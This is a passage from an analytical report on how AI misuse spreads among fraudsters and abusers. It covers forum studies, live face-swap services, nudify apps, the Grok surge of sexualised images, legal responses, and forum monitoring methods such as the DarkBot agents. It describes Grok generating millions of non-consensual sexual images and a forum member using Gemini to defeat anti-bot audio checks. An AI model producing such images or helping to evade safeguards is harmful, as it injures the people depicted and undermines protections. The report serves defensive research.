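Execution attracted 4.1 per cent of all accounts. If people chose their communities independently, about 141 of the 3,478 accounts in extraction would also have posted in execution. The actual number was 259, nearly twice as many. By the same calculation, the other two pairs of later stages also share more accounts than expected, while data acquisition and technique share slightly fewer. The calculation is crude because it ignores differences in how widely people post, but it reverses the result often enough to put both halves of the study's conclusion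 in doubt.

The plain overlaps are more useful for tracing a method. Of the accounts that posted about attacking banks, 56 per cent also posted in the technique communities, as did about 40 per cent of those that posted about laundering and a similar share of those that posted about forgery. Many people who discuss these crimes therefore take part in the discussions where a new method is likely to appear, and could pick it up there directly. But only 4.5 per cent of the technique accounts ever posted about attacking banks.

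### How often members mentioned AI

Sundriyal and colleagues searched the posts and comments for 32 AI-related terms, including the names of chatbots, voice and image tools, and criminal products such as WormGPT. They found at least one of the terms in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 per cent of the total. "ChatGPT" was the most common, with 375 matches, followed by "LLM" (large language model, the technology behind chatbots) with 219 and "deepfake" with 218. The names of five criminal chatbots had only 109 matches in total.

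Average monthly mentions rose from 1.4 before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 29.1 afterwards, according to the study. The study divides by 35 months to get the second figure, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months. Dividing by 38 gives 26.8, about 19 times the earlier average.

| Stage | AI mentions before ChatGPT's release | AI mentions after it | AI share of all the stage's content |
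|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Technique | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Identity | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Execution | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community that makes up the capability stage produced 62 per cent of the mentions of AI. AI first came up in the banking community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the laundering community 27 months after. The researchers infer that AI enters the fraud trade through the preparatory stages and reaches the later ones slowly, if at all.

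The hacking community accounts for most of this pattern. Without it, the difference is very small, with AI appearing in 0.14 per cent of the content in the preparatory stages and 0.11 per cent in the later ones. Relative to how much they wrote, the forgers mentioned AI slightly more often than members of the technique communities did. Mentions of AI do seem scarce in the execution and extraction stages. At a rate of 0.14 per cent, those two stages would have had about 25 mentions instead of eight, but a shortfall of 17 posts and comments over eight years is weak evidence for a theory of how AI spreads among fraudsters.

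Reply counts also hint at how members regard AI. In the hacking community, posts about AI drew no more comments than other posts. In the communities for stolen data, where the subject was still rare, the typical AI post drew eight comments, compared with four for the typical post on other subjects. Sundriyal and colleagues attribute this to novelty. If they are right, a burst of replies may mean that a community has only just come across AI, and isn't evidence that members are using it.

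A keyword search also can't distinguish actual use from jokes, warnings and advertisements. It misses anyone who uses a chatbot without naming it, and the study's keyword list includes no Chinese models, such as DeepSeek.

### Live face-swapping, from custom software to a free service

Sundriyal and colleagues left marketplace channels out of their study, so it provides little evidence about how fraudsters buy methods that others developed. Live face-swapping is a well-documented example of a method they buy. The software replaces a caller's face with another person's during a video call, which helps scammers who have approached a victim with photographs of someone else and then have to appear on camera.

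The best-known seller calls itself Haotian AI and advertises on Telegram. *Haotian AI*, a post on the fraud analyst's blog Frank on Fraud, describes an early version of the business, which offered custom software and advertised hundreds of programmers and dozens of servers. Nobody has confirmed those numbers, and the product probably needed far less invention than they suggest. It is likely based on open-source face-swapping tools, according to beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, which summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media. The investigators concluded that the real value lay in the seller's technical support.

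If so, the people who wrote and shared the open-source tools pioneered this method, and the seller packaged them. Someone who watched only criminal channels would have learned about face-swapping from the advertisements, long after the tools were public.

Mentions of deepfake content aimed at criminal groups rose by more than 600 per cent in the first half of 2024, according to UNODC (2024). PCrisk's *Cybercrime Cartels In South East Asia Leveraging AI* reports that Point Predictive, a fraud-detection company, counted over 37,000 messages with related keywords in 25 Telegram fraud forums in March 2024, ten times as many as in February. Dread had 1,102 mentions of AI in eight years. The two counts are only loosely comparable, because the keywords differ and a few sellers repeating an advertisement can produce thousands of messages, but someone who watched only Dread would have missed most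 of the activity.

In July 2025 Haotian AI added a free automated service on Telegram that swaps faces in still pictures. The service had more than 21,000 members in its first week, according to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025). Some of those members were probably curious and not criminal, since many people swap faces for fun. But a free service lets newcomers try the method before paying, and Rogers associated this trialability with faster adoption.

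By January 2026, a deepfake image service was priced at $10 to $50, a ready-made false identity at up to $15, and the rental of face-swapping software from companies such as Haotian AI at $1,000 to $10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake as a service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. These are asking prices, and the report that mentions them is about the identity-checking industry, which benefits when such tools look cheap and common.

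In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter tests the live face-swapping software in 2026. The other man on a Microsoft Teams call appears with the reporter's face, which stays convincing while he pinches its cheek and covers its nose. He needed only the software and a gaming laptop. The test shows that the product works, whereas buyers of criminal chatbots often had reason to doubt that theirs did.

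404 Media found that the sellers have taken in more than $4 million. At the prices above, that would be between 400 and 4,000 payments, from fewer customers if some renewed. The total is about 140 times the $28,325 that Lin and colleagues traced to WormGPT, although they followed only two of WormGPT's payment addresses for less than two months. Sustained revenue on this scale is better evidence of use than a free channel's member count, because scammers are unlikely to keep paying thousands of dollars for something that doesn't help them.

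Packaged tools don't necessarily replace custom work. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines a related trade on one underground forum, the sale of software that hides malware from antivirus programs. It found that some sellers prepare each order by hand, some run businesses with subscriptions and customer support, and some use Telegram bots that take payment and deliver almost instantly. A significant fraction of sellers delivered poor work or nothing at all. If fraud tools follow the same pattern, an automated service lets unskilled buyers join in, while skilled buyers may still commission better custom tools.

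*A Bulletproof Business* (2026) explains that Telegram suits this trade because it has low barriers to entry, large channels and instant messaging. It adds that many operations share hosting, proxy and mail-sending services, so shutting down one supplier may disrupt several operations. It also notes that earlier research had not combined large-scale detection of these services on Telegram with an analysis of which ones to disrupt first. Researchers still know much more about fraudsters' discussions on forums than about their purchases on Telegram.

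### Losses that victims report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives an official count of AI-related losses in the United States. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. That is 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The FBI did not use the AI label before 2025 and has not published a newer AI total, so the figures can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

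The count includes complaints about crimes other than fraud, such as 763 about harassment or stalking and 95 about threats of violence. The crime types in the FBI's breakdown add up to only 13,496 complaints, so about 8,900 have no listed type.

Investment scams make up about a fifth of the AI-related complaints but account for $632 million, or 71 per cent, of the losses. Other uses of AI that attract a lot of publicity cost victims much less. Businesses lost $30 million to AI-assisted emails and calls in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier. Victims of "distress" scams, which may use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, reported losing just over $5 million.

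The label depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. The FBI notes that investment scams of all kinds cost over $8 billion, and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, since victims can't tell from a well-written message whether a person or AI wrote it. But the figure doesn't prove it, because many of those scams may have used no AI. Victims may also blame AI for a deception that a person carried out unaided.

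Even where AI played a part, it may not have caused the whole loss. The average loss in an AI-related investment complaint was about $145,000, compared with $117,000 in other investment complaints. INTERPOL (2026) reports a much larger difference, with AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but its announcement doesn't explain the calculation. These figures could both be right, since AI may let a gang deceive more people at lower cost without taking much more from each. It is also possible that the most capable gangs took up AI first and would have earned more anyway.

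Scammers have a clear incentive to buy tools, since one investment scam that brings in $145,000 would pay for the most expensive face-swapping rental 14 times over.

Estimates for Asia are far larger but cover every kind of scam. A UN report in July 2026 estimated losses across East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion for 2025, McPherson reports. The UN's estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $37 billion, but it covered only 12 countries and territories in East and Southeast Asia, so comparing the two overstates the growth.

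UNODC's *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2024) calculates the 2023 figure by dividing each country's reported losses by the estimated share of losses that victims report. If victims report $100 million, the estimate is $1 billion at a reporting rate of 10 per cent and $2 billion at 5 per cent. Such figures are useful for judging the size of the problem, but a small error in the reporting rate can shift them by billions, and they can't show how much AI contributed.

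### Why a forum can be quiet while losses are high

Members of the Dread communities mentioned AI about 27 times a month after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 the FBI received about 1,860 AI-related complaints a month. The two numbers measure different things, but anyone judging the threat by the volume of talk on Dread would have greatly underestimated the harm.

The groups behind the largest losses have little need for a public forum. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These enterprises can train workers and distribute software in-house. *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* (Gil, 2026, for UN News) reports that the networks behind them also develop malware, use deepfakes and cloned voices, and sell such capabilities to others. When police raid one compound, the operation often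 moves elsewhere and can take its methods with it.

These groups also buy tools and services out of public view. In April 2025, AsiaNews (2025) described a Mandarin-language marketplace, mainly on Telegram, accessible only through private channels and links. Its vendors sold stolen data, scam software and money laundering to more than 970,000 users, 19 times the number of accounts in the Dread study. Defenders who monitored only open English-language forums would have missed it.

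Packaging a fraud method as a finished product reduces public discussion of it. Someone who builds a face-swapping system from open-source parts may have to ask strangers for help in public, where defenders can count the questions. A customer who rents a finished product can ask the seller's support staff in a private chat. Public questions may therefore become less common just as the number of users begins to rise. Hughes and colleagues suspected a similar pattern when forum threads about mass-produced web articles declined.

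Many uses of AI in fraud need neither a forum nor a seller. The FBI describes scammers who use chat generators to write romantic messages, imitate a company's chief executive or keep thousands of slightly different conversations going. An ordinary chatbot can do much of this without a jailbreak, because a request for a friendly message or a business email looks harmless. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, the security company Trend Micro makes a similar point about deepfakes, which it thinks have gone from novelty to commodity. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against such threats, but the availability of free face-swapping services supports it.

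Another, less alarming explanation is that AI has changed little in the kinds of fraud Dread's members practise. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether AI is of limited use to these fraudsters, has yet to reach them, or is something they prefer not to discuss in a semi-public place.

The FBI's breakdown gives some support to the first possibility. AI-related complaints account for 7.3 per cent of losses to investment scams, but only 0.6 per cent of losses to card and cheque fraud and 0.9 per cent of losses to identity theft. Those last two categories are much closer to what the Dread communities do. Victims of card fraud seldom learn how the thief worked, so the true shares may be higher. Still, Dread's members may say little about AI largely because they commit frauds in which it matters less. Anyone who wants early warning of new investment scams would have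 to look elsewhere, starting with the private markets where scam centres buy their tools.

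## Tracing fake sexual images from hobbyists to mass use

The scam centres behind the largest fraud losses buy their tools in private, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate or colleague can find a tool through a search engine or an app store. "Nudify" sites turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, and the most popular of them drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). That is mainstream abuse by almost any threshold. Journalists wrote about such images almost from the start, so the early warnings also have firm dates.

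### From celebrity videos to one-click undressing

Vice first reported on the Reddit user "deepfakes" on 11 December 2017, when he was almost the only person making face-swapped sexual videos. Making one then took some technical skill, hundreds of pictures of the target and hours of computing. Celebrities were the easiest targets because so many pictures of them were online. A free program called FakeApp soon let people make the videos without programming, but they still had to gather the pictures and wait for the computer to process them.

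Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, 58 days after Vice's report, and the hobbyists regrouped elsewhere. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest later forums, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to a university count that Conger and colleagues cite. That is about 11 videos per person, which suggests that hobbyists still focused on a limited set of well-known people.

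DeepNude, the first one-click undressing program, let anyone who downloaded it produce a fake nude of a woman from a single clothed photo. It was free with a large watermark or $50 without one. Vice reported on it on 26 June 2019, and the developer withdrew it the next day, saying that the risk of misuse was too high, but copies were already circulating.

DeepNude's developer built it with an image-conversion algorithm that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published in 2017, rather than with the Reddit face-swapping code. Someone who tracked only copies of FakeApp would have missed it. But someone watching the Reddit forum could have seen 18 months before DeepNude appeared that many people wanted this kind of image.

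A bot on the messaging app Telegram made the method easier. It ran a version of DeepNude's software, so users could send it a photo and receive a fake nude, again free with a watermark or for about $1.50 without one. The security company Sensity reported in October 2020 that users had publicly posted fake nudes of at least 104,852 women by the end of July. Sensity counted pictures in channels linked to the bot, so the figure excludes those that users kept private. In a poll of the bot's users, 63 per cent said they were mainly interested in women they knew in real life. Respondents may not be typical of all users, but the result fits a tool that needs only one photo.

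Hobbyists with technical skill remained active after simple tools arrived. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the message site 4chan where people post a photo and ask others to make a sexual image from it. Its targets also widened from celebrities to anyone. Requesters need no skill, money or product, so counts of site visits or app downloads miss this use.

### Nudify sites and apps

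By 2023 the method had become a business with customers around the world. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 nudify services in September of that year. This can't be compared with the October 2026 figure of 38 million to calculate growth, because the later figure counts visits instead of visitors and covers fewer sites. Both figures are based on estimates from web-traffic companies.

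Sellers advertised openly. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that investigators found more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and it describes Telegram bots that sell credits for each image. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post on X asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. This openness is the main difference from the fraud trade, and it meant defenders could find these sellers without access to a closed forum.

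Some sellers use the names of real people to attract customers. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. The figure of 50 therefore measures exposure to the trade more than the number of members with fake images in circulation.

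| Step | What the user needed | Price | Where people found it | Best measured number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped videos, from late 2017 | Some skill, hundreds of pictures, hours of computing | Free | A Reddit forum | Nearly 90,000 forum subscribers by February 2018 |
| DeepNude, June 2019 | One photo | Free with a watermark, $50 without | Its own website, then news reports | No firm count, because copies circulated |
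| Telegram bot, 2019–20 | One photo | Free with a watermark, about $1.50 without | Telegram channels | At least 104,852 women in publicly posted images |
| Nudify sites and apps, by 2023 | One photo | Often a free sample, then credits | Search engines, app stores, social media | Over 38 million visits in October 2026 |
| Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026 | A short request under somebody's photo | Free until 8 January | X itself | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |

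### How many images Grok made

Conger and colleagues reported the most cautious estimate of Grok's output, 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 of the images Grok posted between 1 and 7 January through one AI model that picked out pictures of women and another that judged whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The models classed at least 41 per cent as sexual images of women. The researchers then applied that share to the total number of images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January, which they took from an analytics company that collects posts on X.

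The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, estimated the number of sexualised images at about three million over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. The group then applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million. With a sample this large, chance could shift the result by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more, because the group included images of men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

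A third count supports the lower figure. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 Grok images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43 per cent, close to the 41 per cent that Conger and colleagues found with different methods.

The figure for children is less certain, though even the low estimate is large. The Center for Countering Digital Hate identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to more than 23,000 over 11 days. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds an error that nobody has measured.

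These counts don't measure how many of the people pictured had consented. The best evidence on consent comes from a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who read about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported. The counts also leave out pictures that people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, so they understate how many Grok produced in total.

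Grok produced 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so in a little over five hours it made more images than there were videos in the whole Mr. Deepfakes collection. This comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because a still picture takes much less work than a video, but it does show how little effort a user now had to make.

### What X and the regulators did

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were urgently fixing them. The post came from a chatbot, so it is poor evidence of what the chatbot's makers were doing. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement and did not mention the images.

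X imposed its first real restriction on 8 January, when it limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it barred everyone from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction did not apply to the separate Grok app, which reportedly continued to undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

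Ofcom, the British communications regulator, moved quickly for a regulator. It contacted X on 5 January and announced a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). By then X had already introduced its first restriction and most of the images in these estimates existed, so only X could have stopped the surge while it was happening. The investigation was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December.

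### Whether Grok's images spread from pioneers

Grok's users did not have to work out a method, because X supplied the whole capability and they only had to ask. Grok's output jumped fourteenfold when Elon Musk shared two of its images, which fits outside influence (the p in Bass's equation) better than gradual imitation.

Early users still mattered, though less. The Trinity College researcher saw people suggest variations and coach one another on how to word requests. These users spread the practice and refined the requests, but they did not have to make it easier for unskilled people to take part, because X had already removed the need for skill.

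*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an earlier warning, a May 2025 press report that Grok was undressing women on X. That report came more than seven months before the surge. The Quint, which was looking for the start of the December wave, found a first successful request only 14 days before the surge. Someone who relied on that date would have concluded that X had almost no time to prepare.

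Hobbyists' behaviour since 2017 had shown what people would do with such a feature, but not when a large platform would offer one, since that was X's decision. For this kind of abuse, defenders need to watch product launches as well as early communities. X was in the best position to act on both, but its Grok safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites.

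### How long the law took

The table below measures each legal response from two public warnings: Vice's first report on face-swapped pornography, and its first report on DeepNude.

| Legal response | Date | Years after the face-swap report | Years after the DeepNude report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia makes it a crime to share fake nudes in order to harass someone | 1 July 2019 | 1.6 | Five days |
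| England and Wales make it a crime to share fake intimate images without consent | 31 January 2024 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish them | 19 May 2025 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| The same act starts to require platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| EU ban on nudification systems starts to apply | 2 December 2026 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

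The EU ban differs from the others because it applies to the tools. It prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems in the EU that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The agreed text covers both systems built for the purpose and systems sold without reasonable safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), so a general chatbot can fall under it. The ban may not cover many of the Grok pictures, because they showed people in bikinis or underwear.

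The EU banned nudification tools quickly once it began. The Commission proposed the bill that came to include the ban on 19 November 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. Negotiators agreed on the ban the following May, four months after the Grok surge, and it applied 378 days after the proposal. The proposal itself came nearly eight years after Vice's first report. In 2024 the EU had ordered its members to criminalise sharing fake sexual images, but gave them until June 2027 to do so.

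More warning would not have helped much, because governments already had years of warning and did not use it. Better monitoring of hobbyists might have added weeks or months. The EU ban came after abuse had become mainstream, if 38 million visits a month counts as mainstream.

### Whether earlier action had a legal target

One could argue in defense of the slow response that early on there was nothing clear to ban. Face-swapping software has lawful uses in film and satire. Its developers were often anonymous, and anyone could copy the code. Many laws against sharing intimate images assumed a real photograph, so it was unclear whether they covered fakes. A broad ban in 2018 might have restricted ordinary film-makers without stopping the abusers.

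The law still had gaps in 2026. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because British rules cover chatbots only if they let users interact with each other, search the web or produce pornographic material. Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU's strongest duties for platforms apply only to the largest ones, while most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore.

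The argument is good for face-swapping software in 2018 but much weaker from June 2019. DeepNude had one purpose and took payments, which made it an obvious target. Lawmakers could also punish people for sharing the images without regulating the software, as Virginia did that summer. Later, sellers depended on app stores, advertising and web hosts, all run by companies that a regulator could identify and contact.

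Vergnolle argues that the EU already had a suitable law for dealing with Grok. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, yet X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle reads the law as requiring X to cover Grok in those reports. The Commission has not yet ruled on that, but if she is right, regulators had a legal basis for questioning X before the surge.

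However, a clear target does not guarantee results. On the day the EU ban began to apply, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that the tenth, which came under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None refused the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

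One day is too short to judge any law, and the Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. But at least two of the sites said they sent photos to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Regulators can press hosts and payment companies to drop a site, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A ban in 2019 would have faced fewer sellers and far weaker open-weight models, though nobody can show how much abuse it would have prevented.

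## Watching early communities and judging which methods will spread

Journalists wrote about face-swapped pornography when almost nobody was making it. Most misuse methods get no such early publicity, so defenders who want to learn of them early have to search for them. The work has seven steps: choose which communities to watch, collect what their members write, filter out irrelevant posts, read the rest, record the date of each method's first signal, score how likely the method is to spread, and review the score as evidence comes in.

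Dupont and colleagues followed the first four of these steps in their study of how cybercriminals talk about AI, and they describe their choices in enough detail to show the drawbacks of each.

### Choosing sources

Dupont and colleagues used posts collected by Flare Systems, a Canadian threat-intelligence company that employs one of the three researchers. In November 2025 Flare was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces. It also gathered more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels. Its forum archive goes back to 2017 and covers beginners' sites as well as elite ones that vet new members. The researchers say that even the richest universities could not build and maintain anything comparable.

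Anyone who buys such a service depends on the vendor's choice of sites and on its search tools. The vendor also has a reason to make the threat look large. In this case the main conclusion was that criminals had so far achieved little with AI, which goes against the vendor's interest, so Flare's involvement gives little reason to doubt it.

The researchers collected broadly, but four forums supplied 126 of the 163 conversations they kept. All 163 came from forums, so the sample contains nothing from Telegram, where sellers of face-swapping software find customers. Defenders need to choose which sources to watch according to the kind of misuse they are looking for. Jailbreaks circulated early on Reddit and Discord, scam centres buy tools in private markets, and nudify services advertised in app stores, so no single type of source covers all three.

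Source lists also go out of date, as happened when jailbreak sharing moved from Reddit to dedicated websites during 2023. Sundriyal and colleagues propose using AI agents to keep the list current. The agents would track links, aliases and terms across communities, and suggest a new source when members repeatedly mention it or start moving there. The proposal is untested. Following links out of a fraud forum mostly leads to other places that fraudsters visit, and is unlikely to lead to an academic paper on jailbreaks or a new image feature on a social network, so somebody still has to add sources that the known communities never mention.

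### Reading silently or asking questions

Most monitoring is passive: software copies what members post and never replies. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) argue that this is no longer enough, because members know that outsiders are collecting their posts and have moved their most useful discussions to private channels. They built DarkBot, a system of 11 AI agents that poses as an ordinary forum member. Some agents decide whether a thread is relevant and permitted, others plan a question, and others rewrite it in the forum's slang.

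To test DarkBot, the researchers wrote 20 opening posts and published each one on both Dread and BlackHatWorld, a second forum. DarkBot asked follow-up questions in only one copy of each thread. Over seven days, the threads with DarkBot gained an average of 3.85 more items of intelligence, such as the name of a tool, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.37 to 7.38. The threads without DarkBot averaged 7.7 items, so its true effect could be anything from almost no gain to nearly doubling the number of items. The paper's totals, 223 items against 154, imply an average gain of 3.45, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.

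The researchers also started both copies of every thread, so the test compares asking several questions with asking one, which isn't quite the same as comparing talking with silent reading. Other members wrote almost the same number of messages in each set, 90 and 84, which suggests that DarkBot drew out fuller answers rather than more answers.

In a separate trial, DarkBot joined 104 conversations that other people had started. On Dread, only 16 of its 57 threads produced a relevant reply. A few replies were valuable, though. One member revealed that he had already tested a month-old technique for evading security software. In one of the matched threads, another member explained how he used Google's Gemini to get past audio puzzles meant to keep out bots, which let him create GitHub accounts in bulk. The researchers reported this to Google and GitHub.

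No moderator banned DarkBot and no member accused it of being automated. That success is a problem for others who monitor these forums. Some posters are already undercover analysts, who have to join in regularly to stay credible. If defenders also deploy convincing bots, one company may mistake another's question about a new method for a sign of criminal interest.

There are also legal and ethical objections:

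- **Consent.** Forum members did not know that they were talking to software or taking part in research. Bossi and colleagues reply that asking for consent would have defeated the purpose, and they published a general privacy notice on their institution's website, which few members are likely to have seen.
- **Data protection.** Posts under a pseudonym can still identify someone when combined with other information, so the researchers treated everything as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They disguised usernames and planned to delete the raw data. Their university's privacy officers and ethics committee approved the work, but that approval would not cover a company or a police force that copied it.
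- **Encouraging disclosure.** DarkBot may not encourage or assist crime. Even so, a member who answers its question in public also teaches every other reader of the thread.
- **Misuse of the tool.** Software that coaxes information out of criminals can do the same to anyone. The researchers therefore release the code only to approved scientific users.

To limit harm, Bossi and colleagues kept DarkBot away from sexual material, private messages, and forums that require payment, an invitation or proof of affiliation. Some members offered to continue in private, but DarkBot did not follow them. These rules are sensible, but they exclude the private markets that supply scam centres and the boards where people request fake nudes. As a result, talking to members adds little in the places where silent reading is weakest.

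Watching passively is therefore the better default. Asking questions makes most sense later, when a specific method looks dangerous and one missing fact would change the response. An organisation with clear legal authority to ask those questions should be the one to do so.

Reading a community's posts without taking part has its own legal risks. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and software that copies everything on an image board may download some. Collecting only the text avoids much of that risk.

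### Filtering

Dupont and colleagues asked Flare's search tool, in plain English, how forum members discussed AI and its malicious uses. It returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. An AI tool summarised each thread, and the researchers used the summaries to choose 163 threads (1.3 per cent), which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors.

The researchers excluded threads about AI-generated pornography and intimate images, threads about automated cryptocurrency investment (which they took to be mostly scammers preying on other criminals), and long lists of free AI tools. Excluding the threads about sexual images suited a study of cybercrime, and the researchers acknowledge how serious the harm is. They considered these threads peripheral partly because most came from low-level hacking forums. But defenders monitoring AI misuse in general would miss one of its most widespread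 forms if they used the same rule. Filtering out unskilled communities is risky because the methods that spread furthest often need no skill.

A keyword list is the simplest filter, but it lets through many irrelevant posts. For *EventHunter*, a system that groups and ranks forum posts about security threats, Ech-Chammakhy, Motii and colleagues (2025) labelled 14,386 keyword-filtered posts by hand and found 41 per cent irrelevant. Keywords also miss slang, misspellings and new terms, which matters more for new misuse methods because they may not have names yet.

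Language models handle slang better, but their mistakes are harder to spot. Dupont and colleagues cite a separate evaluation in which Flare's system reached 96 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent precision. The precision figure means that nine in ten of the items the system picked out were relevant, but it doesn't measure how many relevant items the system missed. The researchers acknowledge that it may have missed threads written in jargon, especially in languages other than English.

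The remedy is to read a large random sample of the threads the filter rejected. If someone reads 300 of the 12,544 rejected threads and finds none relevant, up to 1 per cent of all the rejects could still be relevant, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be about 125 threads, nearly as many as the researchers kept.

After filtering, a watcher has to decide what to read first. Ech-Chammakhy and colleagues point out that a serious threat may attract only a few posts at first, while trivial subjects attract hundreds. Their system ranks groups of related posts by how recent they are, how credible the source is, and how complete and relevant to defenders the information is.

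### Reading

Dupont and colleagues used AI tools to find, translate and summarise threads, but analysed them by hand. They gave each conversation one of three skill ratings. In 39.9 per cent, nobody showed more knowledge than an ordinary chatbot user. In 28.2 per cent, members could discuss the strengths and flaws of particular AI features and suggest fixes. In the other 31.9 per cent, members seemed able to design and run their own systems. Because the ratings apply to conversations rather than people, one expert answering a dozen beginners could put a thread in the top group.

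Fifty of the threads discussed a total of 27 criminal AI products. WormGPT came up in 13 threads, FraudGPT in nine and DarkGPT in eight. Members asked whether products existed, complained about marketing and traded advice on ordinary chatbots. The researchers concluded from this that criminal use of AI was still "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, and that only a small core of innovators had real expertise.

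That was a reasonable reading of the forums, but two limits the researchers acknowledge can make a forum look more experimental than its members are. Undercover analysts who ask questions to keep up a false identity look just like curious beginners, and experts who have found something that works may not mention it.

The conclusion also applies only to the kinds of crime these forums discuss. In the same year, victims reported large AI-related losses to the FBI, mostly from investment scams. The conclusion is now well over a year old.

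A watcher also has to judge what an ambiguous post means. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 121,032 opening posts from the leaked database of one forum, Nulled. About 26 per cent were openly criminal, 41 per cent were "grey" (legal or illegal depending on context), 30 per cent were harmless, and the rest were unclear. Over two-thirds of users posted only harmless or grey opening posts. The paper also reports that more than a third disclosed a crime at least once. Both figures can't be true of the same users, but the split must be close to two to one. Users who did disclose crimes usually moved gradually from harmless to grey to criminal posts.

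A filter that keeps only openly criminal posts would therefore discard the largest category, and perhaps the early posts of people who later said more. Forum membership is also not good evidence that someone is a criminal. The study is limited because its posts date from 2015 and 2016, long before ChatGPT, and only about one in nine of the forum's contributors ever started a thread. The model's labels also matched those of human labellers on only 83 of 100 test posts.

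People watching early communities can reduce these problems by recording what kind of evidence each post contains. An advertisement, a question, a claim of success and a second person's confirmation differ greatly in strength as evidence, and counting them all as "mentions" hides those differences.

### Dating the first signal

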